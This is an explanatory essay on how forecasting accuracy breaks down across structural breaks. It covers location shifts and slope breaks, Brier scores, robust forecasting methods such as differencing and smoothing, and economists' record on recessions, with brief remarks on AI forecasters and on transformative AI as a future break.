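# How forecasting accuracy degrades across structural breaks, and what that implies for AI

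## Structural breaks, forecasting methods and how accuracy is measured

Every forecast assumes that something from the past will continue, such as a level, a growth rate, a relationship between two quantities or the frequency of an event. A structural break is a lasting change in the process being forecast, so that past patterns stop holding. Financial crises, pandemics, wars, new laws and new technologies have all caused structural breaks. Economists have studied them most closely, because breaks cause many of their worst errors, but epidemiologists and technology forecasters face the same difficulty. If transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, earlier forecasts about the period after its arrival will span a structural break.

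### Kinds of break

A location shift is a lasting change in the average of a series, as when a bridge closes for good and a commute that averaged 30 minutes now averages 45. A slope break is a trend that becomes steeper or flatter, as when a teenager who has been growing six centimetres a year slows to one. The relationship between two variables can also change while each looks ordinary on its own. After a household insulates its loft, for example, a cold week adds less to the gas bill, so a budget based on the old bills will be too high, particularly in cold weather. A snowstorm that doubles the commute for two days is a temporary shock, not a structural break, so it shouldn't change next month's forecast.

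The same event can look like a slope break or a location shift, depending on whether the forecaster plots a variable's level or its growth rate. British productivity grew by an average of 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and has grown by 0.1% a year since the pandemic, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025). The level of productivity has a slope break, and its growth rate has a location shift. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, classify changes in a trend as location shifts too, since both move the average outcome away from an unchanged forecast.

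When a change happens, it is hard to tell whether it will last, though this is easy to see ten years later. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, repeatedly expected productivity growth to pick up again. The Resolution Foundation describes a run of revisions, mostly downwards, with the largest in November 2017. In March 2025 the OBR was still assuming medium-term growth of about 1.25% a year. It cut its forecast again that November, saying that the rebounds it had expected after the pandemic and the energy price crisis had "not materialised", according to BBC News' *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025).

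Whether a change counts as a break also depends on the forecaster's model. Clements and Hendry show this with an equation whose coefficients change at a known date. A model with fixed coefficients breaks on that date. If the model also includes a term that switches on at that date, its coefficients stay constant throughout and it doesn't break. Most forecasters don't know to add such a term in advance, because the events that cause breaks tend to make sense only afterwards.

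Transformative AI would probably cause all of the lasting kinds of break at once. If AI systems came to do most of the work that people do now, output might grow several times faster than in any modern decade, which would be a location shift in the growth rate. Employment might stop rising and falling with output as it has in past business cycles, which would be a changed relationship. Trends in scientific discovery or electricity demand could steepen, and frequencies counted over the past century would come from years in which the main cause was absent. Some series, such as tide heights, would carry on as before, but most of the series that people forecast depend in some way on human labour or research, the inputs that AI would change.

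### Foreseeing a break and adapting to one

A forecaster who wrote in 2006 that American house prices would fall and cause large banks to fail foresaw a structural break. One who missed all of that, but by early 2009 had stopped predicting a return to normal growth in the next quarter, adapted to a break that had already begun. These are different skills, but people who judge track records often treat them as one. A method that adapts well to breaks may have no ability to foresee them.

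*Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) lists six conditions for forecasting a break. The break has to be predictable in principle. Information relevant to predicting it has to exist, and the forecaster has to have that information at the forecast origin, the date on which the forecast is made. The forecasting model has to incorporate the information, and there must be a workable way of choosing that model over others. Finally, the forecasts have to be accurate enough to use, and their uncertainty has to be fairly stated.

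Castle and colleagues use the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami as a physical example. Nobody had usable information on when the undersea earthquake off Sumatra would strike. Once it had struck, known physics could be used to predict when the wave would reach distant coasts. The Pacific already had instruments that could supply the necessary measurements, but the Indian Ocean had none. The financial crisis is a messier case. Subprime lending and high leverage were visible beforehand, but the decision to let the bank Lehman Brothers fail could have gone the other way, and the scale of lending kept off banks' balance sheets became known only later. Castle and colleagues say they have no clear-cut economic example of a break that was forecast before it happened. They add that warnings are hard to score, because if people trust a warning and act on it, the break may never happen and the warning will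 look like an error.

The information that matters is often outside the data a forecaster normally watches. Economists modelled the British public's demand for money using prices, incomes and interest rates. Then a 1984 banking act allowed banks to pay interest on sight deposits, which customers can withdraw on demand, and people began to hold much more money at any given level of income and prices. Forecasters might have anticipated this change by reading the legislation, but not by fitting their models more closely to past prices and incomes.

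A forecaster who did not foresee a break can either try to model the change while it is under way or use a robust forecasting device, a method designed to recover quickly after a break but which produces noisier forecasts in calm times. For example, the OBR could have carried forward recent productivity growth each year without needing a theory of why growth had slowed.

### The methods

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) divides forecasting broadly into time-series forecasting, which projects a sequence of numbers, and judgmental forecasting, which covers questions such as who will win an election. The evidence on structural breaks includes both types.

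The simplest method is the no-change forecast, which predicts that the latest value or the status quo will persist. Trend extrapolation predicts that the recent rate of change will continue. Neither needs any theory, and an elaborate method that cannot beat them adds no accuracy. For events, a similar baseline is the base rate, which is how often the event has occurred in a chosen set of similar past cases, called the reference class. The choice of class can determine the forecast. In 2007, someone estimating the chance of a nationwide fall in American house prices would have found almost no precedent in the decades since the Second World War, but a large one in the 1930s.

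Statistical models estimate patterns from past data with little theory. Structural models add equations from theory, for instance on how households respond to interest rates. (The word "structural" refers here to the theory and has nothing to do with breaks.)

How a model uses its history affects how well it recovers from a break. *SynForecast* (2026) tested this on artificial monthly series in panels of 300. Each panel was copied, and a single jump in level, three times the series' median standard deviation, was added to the copy. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of both versions. A method that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier lost accuracy only when the jump fell within the last season before the forecast. AutoETS, an exponential smoothing method, fits the whole history, so it lost a little accuracy even when the jump was old, but it handled a jump six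 months back far better than the others. A neural network that used only the latest 18 observations did badly when the jump fell among them and was almost unaffected otherwise. All the jumps came before the forecast began, so the experiment measures how well methods adapt to a break that has already happened, not whether they can predict one.

Expert judgment means forecasts by people who know the subject, with or without a model to help them. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, whatever their knowledge of the topic. A pooled forecast is an average of several forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work, explains that breaks are a common reason for pooling because models err in different ways and adapt at different speeds, so averaging them can reduce the error a break causes. Pooling will not help much if all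 the forecasts rely on the same assumption and the break makes it false.

Markets pool judgments through prices. If a contract that pays a dollar in the event of a recession trades at 30 cents, traders are putting the chance at roughly 30%. AI forecasters are newer. Typically, a language model searches for recent information, breaks the question into smaller ones and produces a probability, and the system combines several such runs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark, though the human results were extrapolated from predictions collected in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots in that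 season's contest, but by a margin far too small to be significant.

### Scoring forecasts

For quantities such as inflation, forecasters usually report the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. It equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. After a location shift, an unrevised forecast keeps missing in the same direction, which is why these shifts reduce accuracy the most. Clements and Hendry compare a method's accuracy with that of a rival method and with the method's own past performance. Economists use the term "forecast failure" when a method is much less accurate than its past record had led its users to expect.

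Forecasts of events come as probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. One test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, about 30% turn out wet. The other common measure is the Brier score. Code each outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability *p*, square the difference, and average over all the questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On an earlier set of ForecastBench questions, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model in the sample 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

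The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true probability of an event is *r*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of

*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*² = *r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)².

The forecaster cannot control *r*(1 − *r*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The remaining term penalizes any forecast other than *r*.

Suppose that recessions occur in 12% of years, roughly their frequency in international records. A forecaster who always says 12% scores 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. Always saying 0% adds a penalty of 0.12² = 0.0144, for a total of 0.12, so a forecaster who never predicts a recession loses very little. The table shows these scores for a century with 12 recessions. It also covers an analyst who says "one in three" in 36 of the years, including all 12 with recessions, and 0% in the rest, and a pessimist who predicts a recession with certainty every year.

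| Forecaster | Brier score, all years | Recession years only | Other years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.120 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Always 12% | 0.106 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| One in three in 36 years, 0% otherwise | 0.080 | 0.444 | 0.030 |
| Always 100% | 0.880 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The analyst flagged every recession but scored only 0.04 better than the forecaster who flagged none. Over a long record, the score depends mostly on the calm years, even though the recession years matter more.

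Meteorologists met this problem in 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported tornado forecasts that were 96.6% correct overall. Within two months, the critic G. K. Gilbert pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a real achievement that the overall percentage did not show.

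Recession forecasts show the opposite case, in which forecasts with respectable scores had little predictive value. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lahiri and Wang, 2006) examined the probabilities that professional forecasters gave for a fall in US output between 1968 and 2004, when output fell in 14% of quarters. Brier scores ran from 0.077 for the current quarter to 0.127 for four quarters ahead, and the forecasts passed a calibration test at every horizon. Compared with a constant forecast of 14%, a figure known only in hindsight, the current-quarter forecasts scored 36% better and the year-ahead forecasts 5% worse. A year ahead, the average stated probability was 18% both before quarters in which output fell and before quarters in which it did not. Catching 90% of the declines a year ahead would have meant false alarms in 91% of the other quarters. The year-ahead forecasts lacked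 resolution, the ability to distinguish quarters in which output would fall from those in which it would not. A raw Brier score doesn't measure resolution separately, which is why *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares AI models' scores on 3,000 prediction-market questions with those of a base-rate forecast.

Scoring forecasters only on years with a structural break can favor the worse forecaster. The pessimist in the table gets a perfect score that way. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to compare a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to the same forecasts. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as high over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but lower on the most extreme 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). Much of the fame that forecasters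 gained after the 2008 crisis rested on a similar selection of cases.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what was predicted, rather than by what happened, and then averaging the outcomes within each group. This way, false alarms are counted. The groups are small for structural breaks, since a forecaster may live through one pandemic and two or three financial crises. Someone who predicted the 2008 crash deserves credit, but how much depends on how many other crashes they predicted, which few people record.

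## What theory and simulation say about forecasting across a break

Clements and Hendry (2008) conclude in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* that location shifts are the main cause of forecast failure. Their conclusion rests on a theory they began publishing in the 1990s and later extended with Jennifer Castle. The theory assumes that economies shift at times nobody anticipates, that the data are inaccurate, and that every model is wrong in ways its users don't know about. They argue that missing variables and too little data, which people tend to blame when a forecast goes badly wrong, rarely cause forecast failure by themselves.

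### Why a change in the mean does the most damage

Take a café that forecasts its daily sales of cold drinks in summer. Sales depend on the temperature:

*y* = *θ* + *β*(*x* − *κ*) + *ε*

Here *y* is the day's sales, *θ* is average sales, *x* is the temperature, *κ* is the average temperature, *β* is the number of extra drinks sold per degree, and *ε* is random noise that averages zero.

Suppose the owner has never thought about temperature and forecasts *θ* every day. The forecasts are too low on hot days and too high on cool ones, but they were wrong in the same way last summer, so the owner already knows how large the errors usually are. In a stable world, a wrong model usually forecasts about as well as it fitted the past. Exceptions include a model that leaves out a trend, whose errors soon grow, and a model with nearly as many coefficients as observations, which fits the past much better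 than it forecasts.

Now suppose that a large office nearby closes and average sales fall from *θ* to *θ**. Even the best possible model of the old café, with temperature included and every coefficient exactly right, still forecasts *θ* + *β*(*x* − *κ*). Sales are now *θ** + *β*(*x* − *κ*) + *ε*, so they differ from the forecast by an average of *θ** − *θ* until someone changes the model. No test on sales before the closure could have revealed a fault, because the model was correct then.

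Finally, suppose that average sales stay the same but the café puts tables outside, so the weather matters more and *β* rises to *β**. The forecast error becomes (*β** − *β*)(*x* − *κ*) + *ε*. Since *x* − *κ* averages zero, the forecasts have no bias, but the variance of the error rises by (*β** − *β*)² times the variance of temperature.

The extra noise can be large. In units where the noise and the temperature both have a variance of 1, a fall of 2 in the mean raises the mean squared error from 1 to 5, and so does a rise of 2 in *β*. But the errors from the change in *β* partly cancel from day to day. If hot and cool days come at random, total sales over 30 days will typically be about 12 away from the forecast. After the fall in the mean, they will be about 60 below it.

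Clements and Hendry illustrate the contrast with a simulation of two linked series, each of which depends on last period's values of both. They first changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 standard deviations of the noise while keeping the long-run means fixed. A plot of the resulting series looks almost identical to one with no break. When they changed only the means, by three standard deviations, both series jumped to clearly different levels.

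That simulation may make changes in relationships look safer than they usually are, because it held the long-run means constant. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, study a series in which each value equals an intercept *γ*, plus a fraction *ρ* of the previous value, plus noise. Its long-run mean is *γ*/(1 − *ρ*), which is 50 when *γ* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.9. If *ρ* falls to 0.8 and the intercept stays the same, the mean falls to 25, so a modest change in how long shocks persist causes a very large location shift. Changes in relationships are harmless on average only when something else offsets their effect on the mean, and there is no general reason to expect that.

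Wider error bands don't solve the problem either. Financial analysts often allow for surprises by using a fat-tailed distribution, which gives extreme values a higher probability than the normal curve does. After one extreme value, such a distribution still puts the next value near the old mean, but after a location shift the next value will probably be near the new one. Wide bands may cover the first surprise, but the analyst will still centre every later forecast on the old mean.

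### Models that return to an old equilibrium

Many economic models contain an equilibrium, a level to which a variable tends to return. If a country's unemployment rate tends to return to 5%, with 30% of any gap closing each year, the forecast for next year is *x* − 0.3(*x* − 5), where *x* is this year's rate. At 7% unemployment, the forecast is 6.4%. In calm times, including this pull towards the equilibrium makes forecasts more accurate.

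Suppose the equilibrium rises to 8%. Leaving out noise, unemployment climbs from 5% to 5.9%, then to 6.5% and 7.0%. The model forecasts 5.0%, 5.6% and 6.1% for those three years because its equation still uses the old equilibrium. Every forecast is 0.9 points too low (30% of the three-point shift), even after unemployment has settled at 8%.

Economists used to call these "error-correction models". Clements and Hendry prefer "equilibrium-correction" because the models do not correct their errors when the equilibrium moves. The class is very large and includes ordinary regressions, vector autoregressions (in which several variables depend on one another's past values), the theory-based models that many central banks use, and the standard models of financial volatility.

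A real example is British money demand after the 1984 banking act, which let banks pay interest on sight deposits. Clements and Hendry used a model that had been stable for almost a decade but did not include the interest rate on the deposits themselves. It repeatedly forecast falls in the real money stock during the fastest rise on record, and almost all the outcomes from mid-1985 to mid-1989 fell outside its 95% ranges. When they differenced the same estimated model, a procedure explained below, most of the bias disappeared.

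### The remedies and their costs

The standard remedies all make the forecast depend more on recent data. They can shorten the run of errors after a break, but they can't prevent the first error, because the data available when that forecast is made don't yet reflect the break.

Differencing means subtracting last period's equation from this period's, which removes anything constant, including the old equilibrium. In the unemployment example, the forecast change becomes 70% of the latest change. The differenced model still misses the first rise of 0.9 points, but it then correctly forecasts a further rise of 0.63 points. Differencing also adds last period's noise to the forecast, which doubles the variance of one-step errors if the original model was correct (Hendry 2005, *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*).

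With an intercept correction, the forecaster adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the model's forecast was 0.9 points too low last year, the forecaster adds 0.9 points to this year's. Published economic forecasts often include such adjustments, sometimes called "add factors". Clements and Hendry show that a full correction turns the model into a differenced one, so it brings the same benefit and the same noise.

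Exponential smoothing averages past values, with weights that shrink steadily with age. A damping parameter *λ* between 0 and 1 sets how slowly they shrink. At *λ* = 0 the method becomes the no-change forecast, and as *λ* approaches 1 new data barely change the forecast. A shorter estimation window is a cruder way to discount the past, since it gives old observations no weight at all. Hendry notes that pooling forecasts can help even if a different method responds to each break.

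Suppose a series varies at random around a fixed mean, with a noise variance of 1, until the mean shifts by 2. A forecaster who keeps using the old mean has a mean squared error of 1 before the break and 1 + 2² = 5 afterwards. The no-change forecast has a mean squared error of 2 before the break, because the noise in the latest value and the noise in the next one both add to the error. It returns to 2 as soon as one post-break value is available. The table also includes an average of the last four values, exponential smoothing with *λ* = 0.5, and an equal pool of the old mean and the latest value.

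| Period being forecast | Old mean | Latest value | Average of last four | Smoothing, *λ* = 0.5 | Pool of old mean and latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| First period at the new mean | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.25 | 5.33 | 5.25 |
| Second | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| Third | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.58 | 2.25 |
| Fifth | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 2.25 |

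Excluding the first miss, which every method makes, suppose a fraction *p* of the remaining periods are post-break. For a shift of two standard deviations, the old mean has an average squared error of 1 + 4*p*, against 2 for the latest value, so the no-change forecast is more accurate once more than a quarter of periods are post-break. The pool beats both forecasts whenever *p* is between about 8% and 75%, a wide range that helps a forecaster who doesn't know how common breaks are. For a shift of three standard deviations, the no-change forecast beats the old mean once more than one period in nine is post-break. For a shift of one standard deviation, it never does.

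Hendry puts the frequency of breaks in annual British output since 1880 at roughly 15% of years, or one every six or seven years. If shifts of 2 arrived regularly at that rate in the simple series, the average squared error, now including the first miss after each shift, would be about 2.6 for the latest value, 2.4 for the four-period average and 2.1 for smoothing. The latest value recovers fastest after a shift but has the largest average error here, because its errors are larger in calm periods.

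These numbers apply when the noise in each period is independent of the noise in the next. In many economic series, shocks linger, so the latest value is useful for forecasting even without a break. Hendry shows that in such cases the error variance of a differencing method need not double, and can even be lower than that of a badly specified model.

How often forecasts are updated also affects which method does best. Clements and Hendry describe a study of the model used by Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. When all 12 quarters were forecast at once, the bank's model did best and a method that differences the data twice did worst. When the researchers split the same 12 quarters into three parts and made a new forecast for each, the twice-differenced method did best. Restarting lets a robust forecasting method pick up shifts that have already happened, while over a long horizon its noise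 builds up.

A harder problem is that a surprising new figure may be a measurement error, since early economic data often get revised. If the figure reflects a real shift, the forecaster should move the next forecast towards it, but if it is an error, the next value will probably return towards its earlier level. Hendry points out that the two cases call for corrections of opposite sign. A forecaster can't tell them apart from one observation, which is an argument for moving the forecast part of the way, as smoothing does.

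Knowing the cause of a break improves forecasts more than any of these devices. Hendry compared forecasts of quarterly growth in real money after the banking act. The typical error, which combines the average error with the spread, was about 1.5% for a causal model that included the interest paid on deposits, 1.8% for a method that repeated average growth over the past year, and 2.25% for one that repeated the latest growth rate. The causal model had an average error of 0.9%, while repeating the latest growth rate gave almost none. But the causal model's errors varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.19% rather than 2.25%.

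The comparison overstates how well the causal model would forecast, because Hendry gave it current values of its explanatory variables. A real forecaster in 1984 would have had to predict the deposit rate, and in the full system of equations the break moved from money demand to that interest rate. Hendry likewise argues that a model of inflation that included oil prices would still have failed in the oil crisis of the 1970s unless it could also forecast them. Someone could add a model of oil supply, but sooner or later there would be a jump that the system did not predict.

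### How much history to use

Most forecasters re-estimate their models as new data arrive, but if they use all the available history, their estimate of the mean adjusts slowly after a break. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations and a break halfway through. The average of all 500 lies midway between the old mean and the new one, while the average of the latest 250 uses only post-break data.

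For a shift of 2, the long window gives an estimate that is wrong by 1, which adds 1 to the mean squared error. The short window's only drawback is that it has fewer data, which adds just 0.002 when the noise variance is 1. The long window would be better only for shifts smaller than about 0.09 standard deviations. The short window adds so little error because the break in this example is 250 observations back. Five observations after a break, a window of only new data has five points, and the forecaster may not yet know that anything has changed.

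One solution is to choose the window based on recent forecast performance. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tests this on simulated data, using regressions that summarize many series in a few common factors. With no instability, the root mean squared error was close to that of a full-sample estimate. With a sudden break or a gradual change, it could be at least 28% lower.

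### When a trend changes slope

An unrevised forecast is wrong by a constant amount after a location shift, but its error grows with the horizon after a slope break. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every seven months and begins to double every four, roughly the change researchers have reported for one measure of AI capability around 2024. After a year, the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(12/4) = 8. A forecast from the old trend gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, which is too low by a factor of 2.4. The forecast is too low by a factor of 5.9 after two years and 14 after three.

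Starting again from the latest value removes the accumulated error, but the growth rate is still wrong. If a forecaster does this every month and keeps the seven-month doubling time, the one-month forecasts will be only about 7% too low, but every one-year forecast will still be too low by a factor of 2.4. Someone who checks only the one-month forecasts could easily mistake the errors for noise.

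The remedy is to re-estimate the slope from recent data, but this is noisier than re-estimating a level, because extrapolation multiplies any error in the slope by the length of the horizon. Suppose each monthly measurement is typically off by a tenth of a doubling, or about 7%. A forecaster who projects the growth between the last two months forward for a year will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.4, which is worse than staying with the old trend. Waiting until six months after the break and measuring growth over that whole period cuts the typical error to a factor of about 1.3, but by then the quantity has almost tripled.

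### Simulated breaks and real ones

More realistic simulations show how large the differences between methods can be. *SynForecast*, a November 2026 study, used five panels of 300 artificial monthly series, each 144 months long with a jump of three standard deviations. The table shows the average error over the last 18 months, divided by the average error from repeating the previous year's values within the earlier data.

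| Position of the jump | Same month last year | AutoETS (exponential smoothing) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 18 months before | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

The neural network was the most accurate method in calm conditions but had more than twice the error of AutoETS when the jump came six months before the forecast. Even a jump six years before the forecast made AutoETS slightly less accurate, probably because a jump anywhere in the history leads the method to put more weight on recent values, which makes its forecasts noisier. When the jump came after the forecast origin (bottom row), the three methods did almost equally badly.

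The researchers work at Nixtla, which makes the SynForecast software. The network was small, and a larger one with a longer memory might do better. Even so, the table is a reason not to choose a method by its accuracy in a stable period.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry tested whether finding the old breaks in the data and modelling them explicitly improves forecasts. In their simulations, which had 10,000 repetitions, a series of 45 observations shifted and later shifted back. No approach was best throughout. A simple autoregression, which forecasts from the previous value and ignores the breaks, was sometimes the most accurate method and sometimes the least. Robust versions of the models had much smaller errors in about half of the comparisons, but making the correct equation robust often made its forecasts less accurate.

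They also found that fitting past breaks more closely can make forecasts worse. They fitted a model of British wage growth to data from 1862 to 2009 and then forecast 2010 to 2018. Ignoring past breaks gave a typical error of 1.89 percentage points. Adding shifts in level for the breaks they detected improved the fit but raised the forecast error to 3.36 points. Letting some of those breaks change the dynamics, instead of just the level, reduced the error to 2.59 points. For unemployment, a similar change reduced the error from 0.65 to 0.40 points. The wage result suggests that a forecaster can date a break correctly and still model it in a way that makes the forecast worse.

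Simulations can't show how much any of this matters in practice, because the researcher chooses how often breaks occur and how large they are, and those choices determine whether a robust forecasting device is worth using. The simulated breaks also tend to be single jumps in an otherwise stable series, whereas a real change may take years and may overlap with others while statisticians are still revising the data. And simulations leave out information from outside the series, such as the text of a banking act, that a forecaster could have used to anticipate the break.

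Comparisons on real data avoid some of these problems. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series*, published by the Montreal research centre CIRANO, compared models that treat breaks in different ways. It covered 60 quarterly and monthly series, according to a Tinbergen Institute abstract (2014). Breaks were present and mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of them, but no single model was consistently the best. Modelling the break process explicitly was often important for good forecasts, though in many other cases an ordinary regression on a moving window of recent data did well. In tests on British output and unemployment around the 2008 recession, the best method also depended on the series. A forecaster who has to choose a method in advance therefore needs a view about which kinds of break are likely, and past data may not provide one.

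## Economic forecasts through recessions, the pandemic and the inflation surge

Economists have published forecasts of output and inflation for decades, so there is a long record of what they predicted before they knew the outcome. Those forecasts are a harder test of accuracy than a simulation or a model fitted afterwards. They test judgment as well as statistics, because the forecasters could use news that no model contained.

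Most of the forecasting record concerns recessions. Some recessions are temporary shocks and others, like Britain's after 2008, are structural breaks. In both cases, the forecaster has to predict a large departure from normal and then judge how long it will last.

### A record of 153 recessions

In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared private and official forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The private forecasts were the average, or consensus, of those collected by Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys economists in each country. The official forecasts came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes them every April and October. An and colleagues counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

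The table shows how many of those recessions the forecasters had predicted at each of four dates, how often they predicted a recession that did not happen, and how far their growth forecasts for the recession years exceeded actual growth.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, consensus | Recessions foreseen, IMF | False alarms, consensus | False alarms, IMF | Average error, consensus (points) | Average error, IMF (points) |
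|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 18 | 11 | 4.82 | 5.15 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 | 27 | 24 | 2.01 | 1.94 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 | 33 | 27 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

In April of the year before, the consensus predicted only 13 recessions in the whole data set, of which 5 happened and 8 did not. The false alarm rate was very low, at 8 in 1,153 years without a recession, because forecasters almost never predicted one. In October of the recession year, the consensus still predicted growth in 35 of the 153 cases. In January 2008, the forecast for the United States in 2009 was growth of about 3%. Over the next two years, it moved down step by step to the actual fall of about 3%.

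The IMF did no better than the private forecasters. The correlation between their errors was above 0.9, so averaging their forecasts would hardly have helped. Central bankers missed recessions too. In late August 1990, a month into an American recession, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan told colleagues that people who thought one had already begun were "reasonably certain to be wrong", according to a 2014 column by Hites Ahir and Prakash Loungani on the economics website VoxEU.

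The count of missed recessions makes the forecasters look worse than they were. Suppose an economist sees a 20% chance that output will fall by 2% next year and an 80% chance that it will grow by 3%. The right forecast to publish is the average, 2% growth, even though the economist thinks a recession is much more likely than usual. A growth forecast normally drops below zero only when a recession seems about as likely as not, and a recession should seldom seem that likely a year ahead.

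The average errors also overstate how badly forecasters did, because they cover only years chosen for their bad outcomes. The consensus early in the year before a recession is better evidence of their difficulty. It was almost the same as for any other year, about 3% growth in advanced economies and 4.5% in emerging ones. Lahiri and Wang found that the probabilities forecasters gave for an American recession a year ahead were also little help in distinguishing recessions from other periods. Forecasts for recession years began to fall below the rest around the middle of the year before, so forecasters noticed trouble well before they predicted a contraction.

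The 153 recessions also provide less independent evidence than 153 unrelated ones would, because 40 of them fell in 2009. This makes it harder to judge whether forecasters have improved. By April of the recession year, the consensus had predicted 25 of the 70 recessions before 2008 and 59 of the 83 from 2008 onwards. But nearly half of the later group fell in 2009, and by April of that year forecasters already knew about the financial crisis.

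Forecasters became more willing to predict recessions just after the worst of the crisis, but the change didn't last. In the sample for 2008–09 in Ahir and Loungani's column, the consensus forecast had included none of the 62 recessions by September of the previous year. In September 2009 the consensus predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010, three of which occurred. Forecasters then missed most of the recessions of 2011 and 2012.

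### Why forecasters miss recessions

An and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that forecasters don't update often enough. The consensus forecast for recession years changed every month but didn't fall far enough.

A related explanation is that forecasters revise their forecasts too cautiously. The economist William Nordhaus described this habit in 1987, writing that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". A good forecast already includes everything the forecaster knows, so one revision shouldn't help predict the next. An and colleagues tested this on all years, including those without recessions, which avoids choosing years by their outcome. When the consensus forecast for a given year fell by one point between October and April, it tended to fall by another 0.35 points by the following October. For IMF forecasts, the further fall was 0.21 points.

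These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much slow revision matters. In recession years, the consensus fell by an average of 2.8 points between the previous October and April. A reader who knew about slow revision could have subtracted another 1.0 point (0.35 × 2.8), which would have halved the average April error. The same correction would have barely helped a year ahead, because the consensus fell by only about 1.0 point between April and October of the year before. Even if the coefficient of 0.35 applied then too, the correction would have taken less than 0.4 points off an error of 4.8. Slow revision makes forecasters late to recognize how deep a recession is, but it can't explain why they fail to predict one.

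Even the April correction would have been unreliable for a single country. Looking only at recession years, An and colleagues found no significant link between the size of one revision and the next. Forecasts kept falling on average, but the countries with the largest early cuts didn't reliably have the largest later cuts.

Missing information is a more plausible reason for the year-ahead failures. Data arrive late, and some recessions follow events that are themselves hard to predict, such as financial crises. But when An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the pattern barely changed, so those crises aren't the main reason. Their check doesn't cover wars, oil shocks or political upheavals. Recessions with banking crises may even come with more warning. Ahir and Loungani found that forecasters started lowering their forecasts earlier for these recessions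 than for others, but even the last forecast of the year greatly underestimated the damage.

Forecasters may also have weak incentives to predict a recession, because a false alarm may lose them clients, while missing a recession along with everybody else does them little harm. This would explain why there are so few false alarms. To test it, An and colleagues looked at 175 booms, which they defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasters missed these too. Forecasts for boom years started at the normal average, began to rise around the middle of the year before, and were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the boom year. Later data revisions may account for some of that gap.

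An and colleagues take the missed booms as some support for the view that forecasters miss recessions because they lack information, rather than because they have weak incentives to predict them, since forecasters don't lose clients by announcing good news. But that argument counts only against one incentive problem, the fear of wrongly predicting a recession. A forecaster who was afraid of standing apart from colleagues would shade every forecast towards the average, and would miss both booms and recessions.

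Models that pull their forecasts back to an old equilibrium would produce the same pattern, since they rarely forecast a large swing in either direction unless someone adjusts them by hand. The archive isn't enough to separate this effect from herding, because both keep forecasts too close to the average. Tests of individual models can show how much the pull towards equilibrium adds to forecast errors.

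### British output and unemployment after 2008

In February 2007 the Bank of England forecast steady growth through 2009. A year later it expected a distinct slowdown, but nothing like the collapse at the end of 2008, when output was falling at an annual rate of about 9%. *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models* (Hendry and Mizon, 2012) used this episode to compare an ordinary model with a robust forecasting device.

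The ordinary model, fitted to British growth from 1989 to 2007, forecast growth as 1.2% plus 0.537 times the latest growth rate, apart from a term for a single quarter in 1990. This equation implies a long-run average of 1.2/(1 − 0.537), or about 2.6%, and the model always pulled its forecasts back towards that rate. The robust version forecast growth as the latest growth rate plus half of its latest change.

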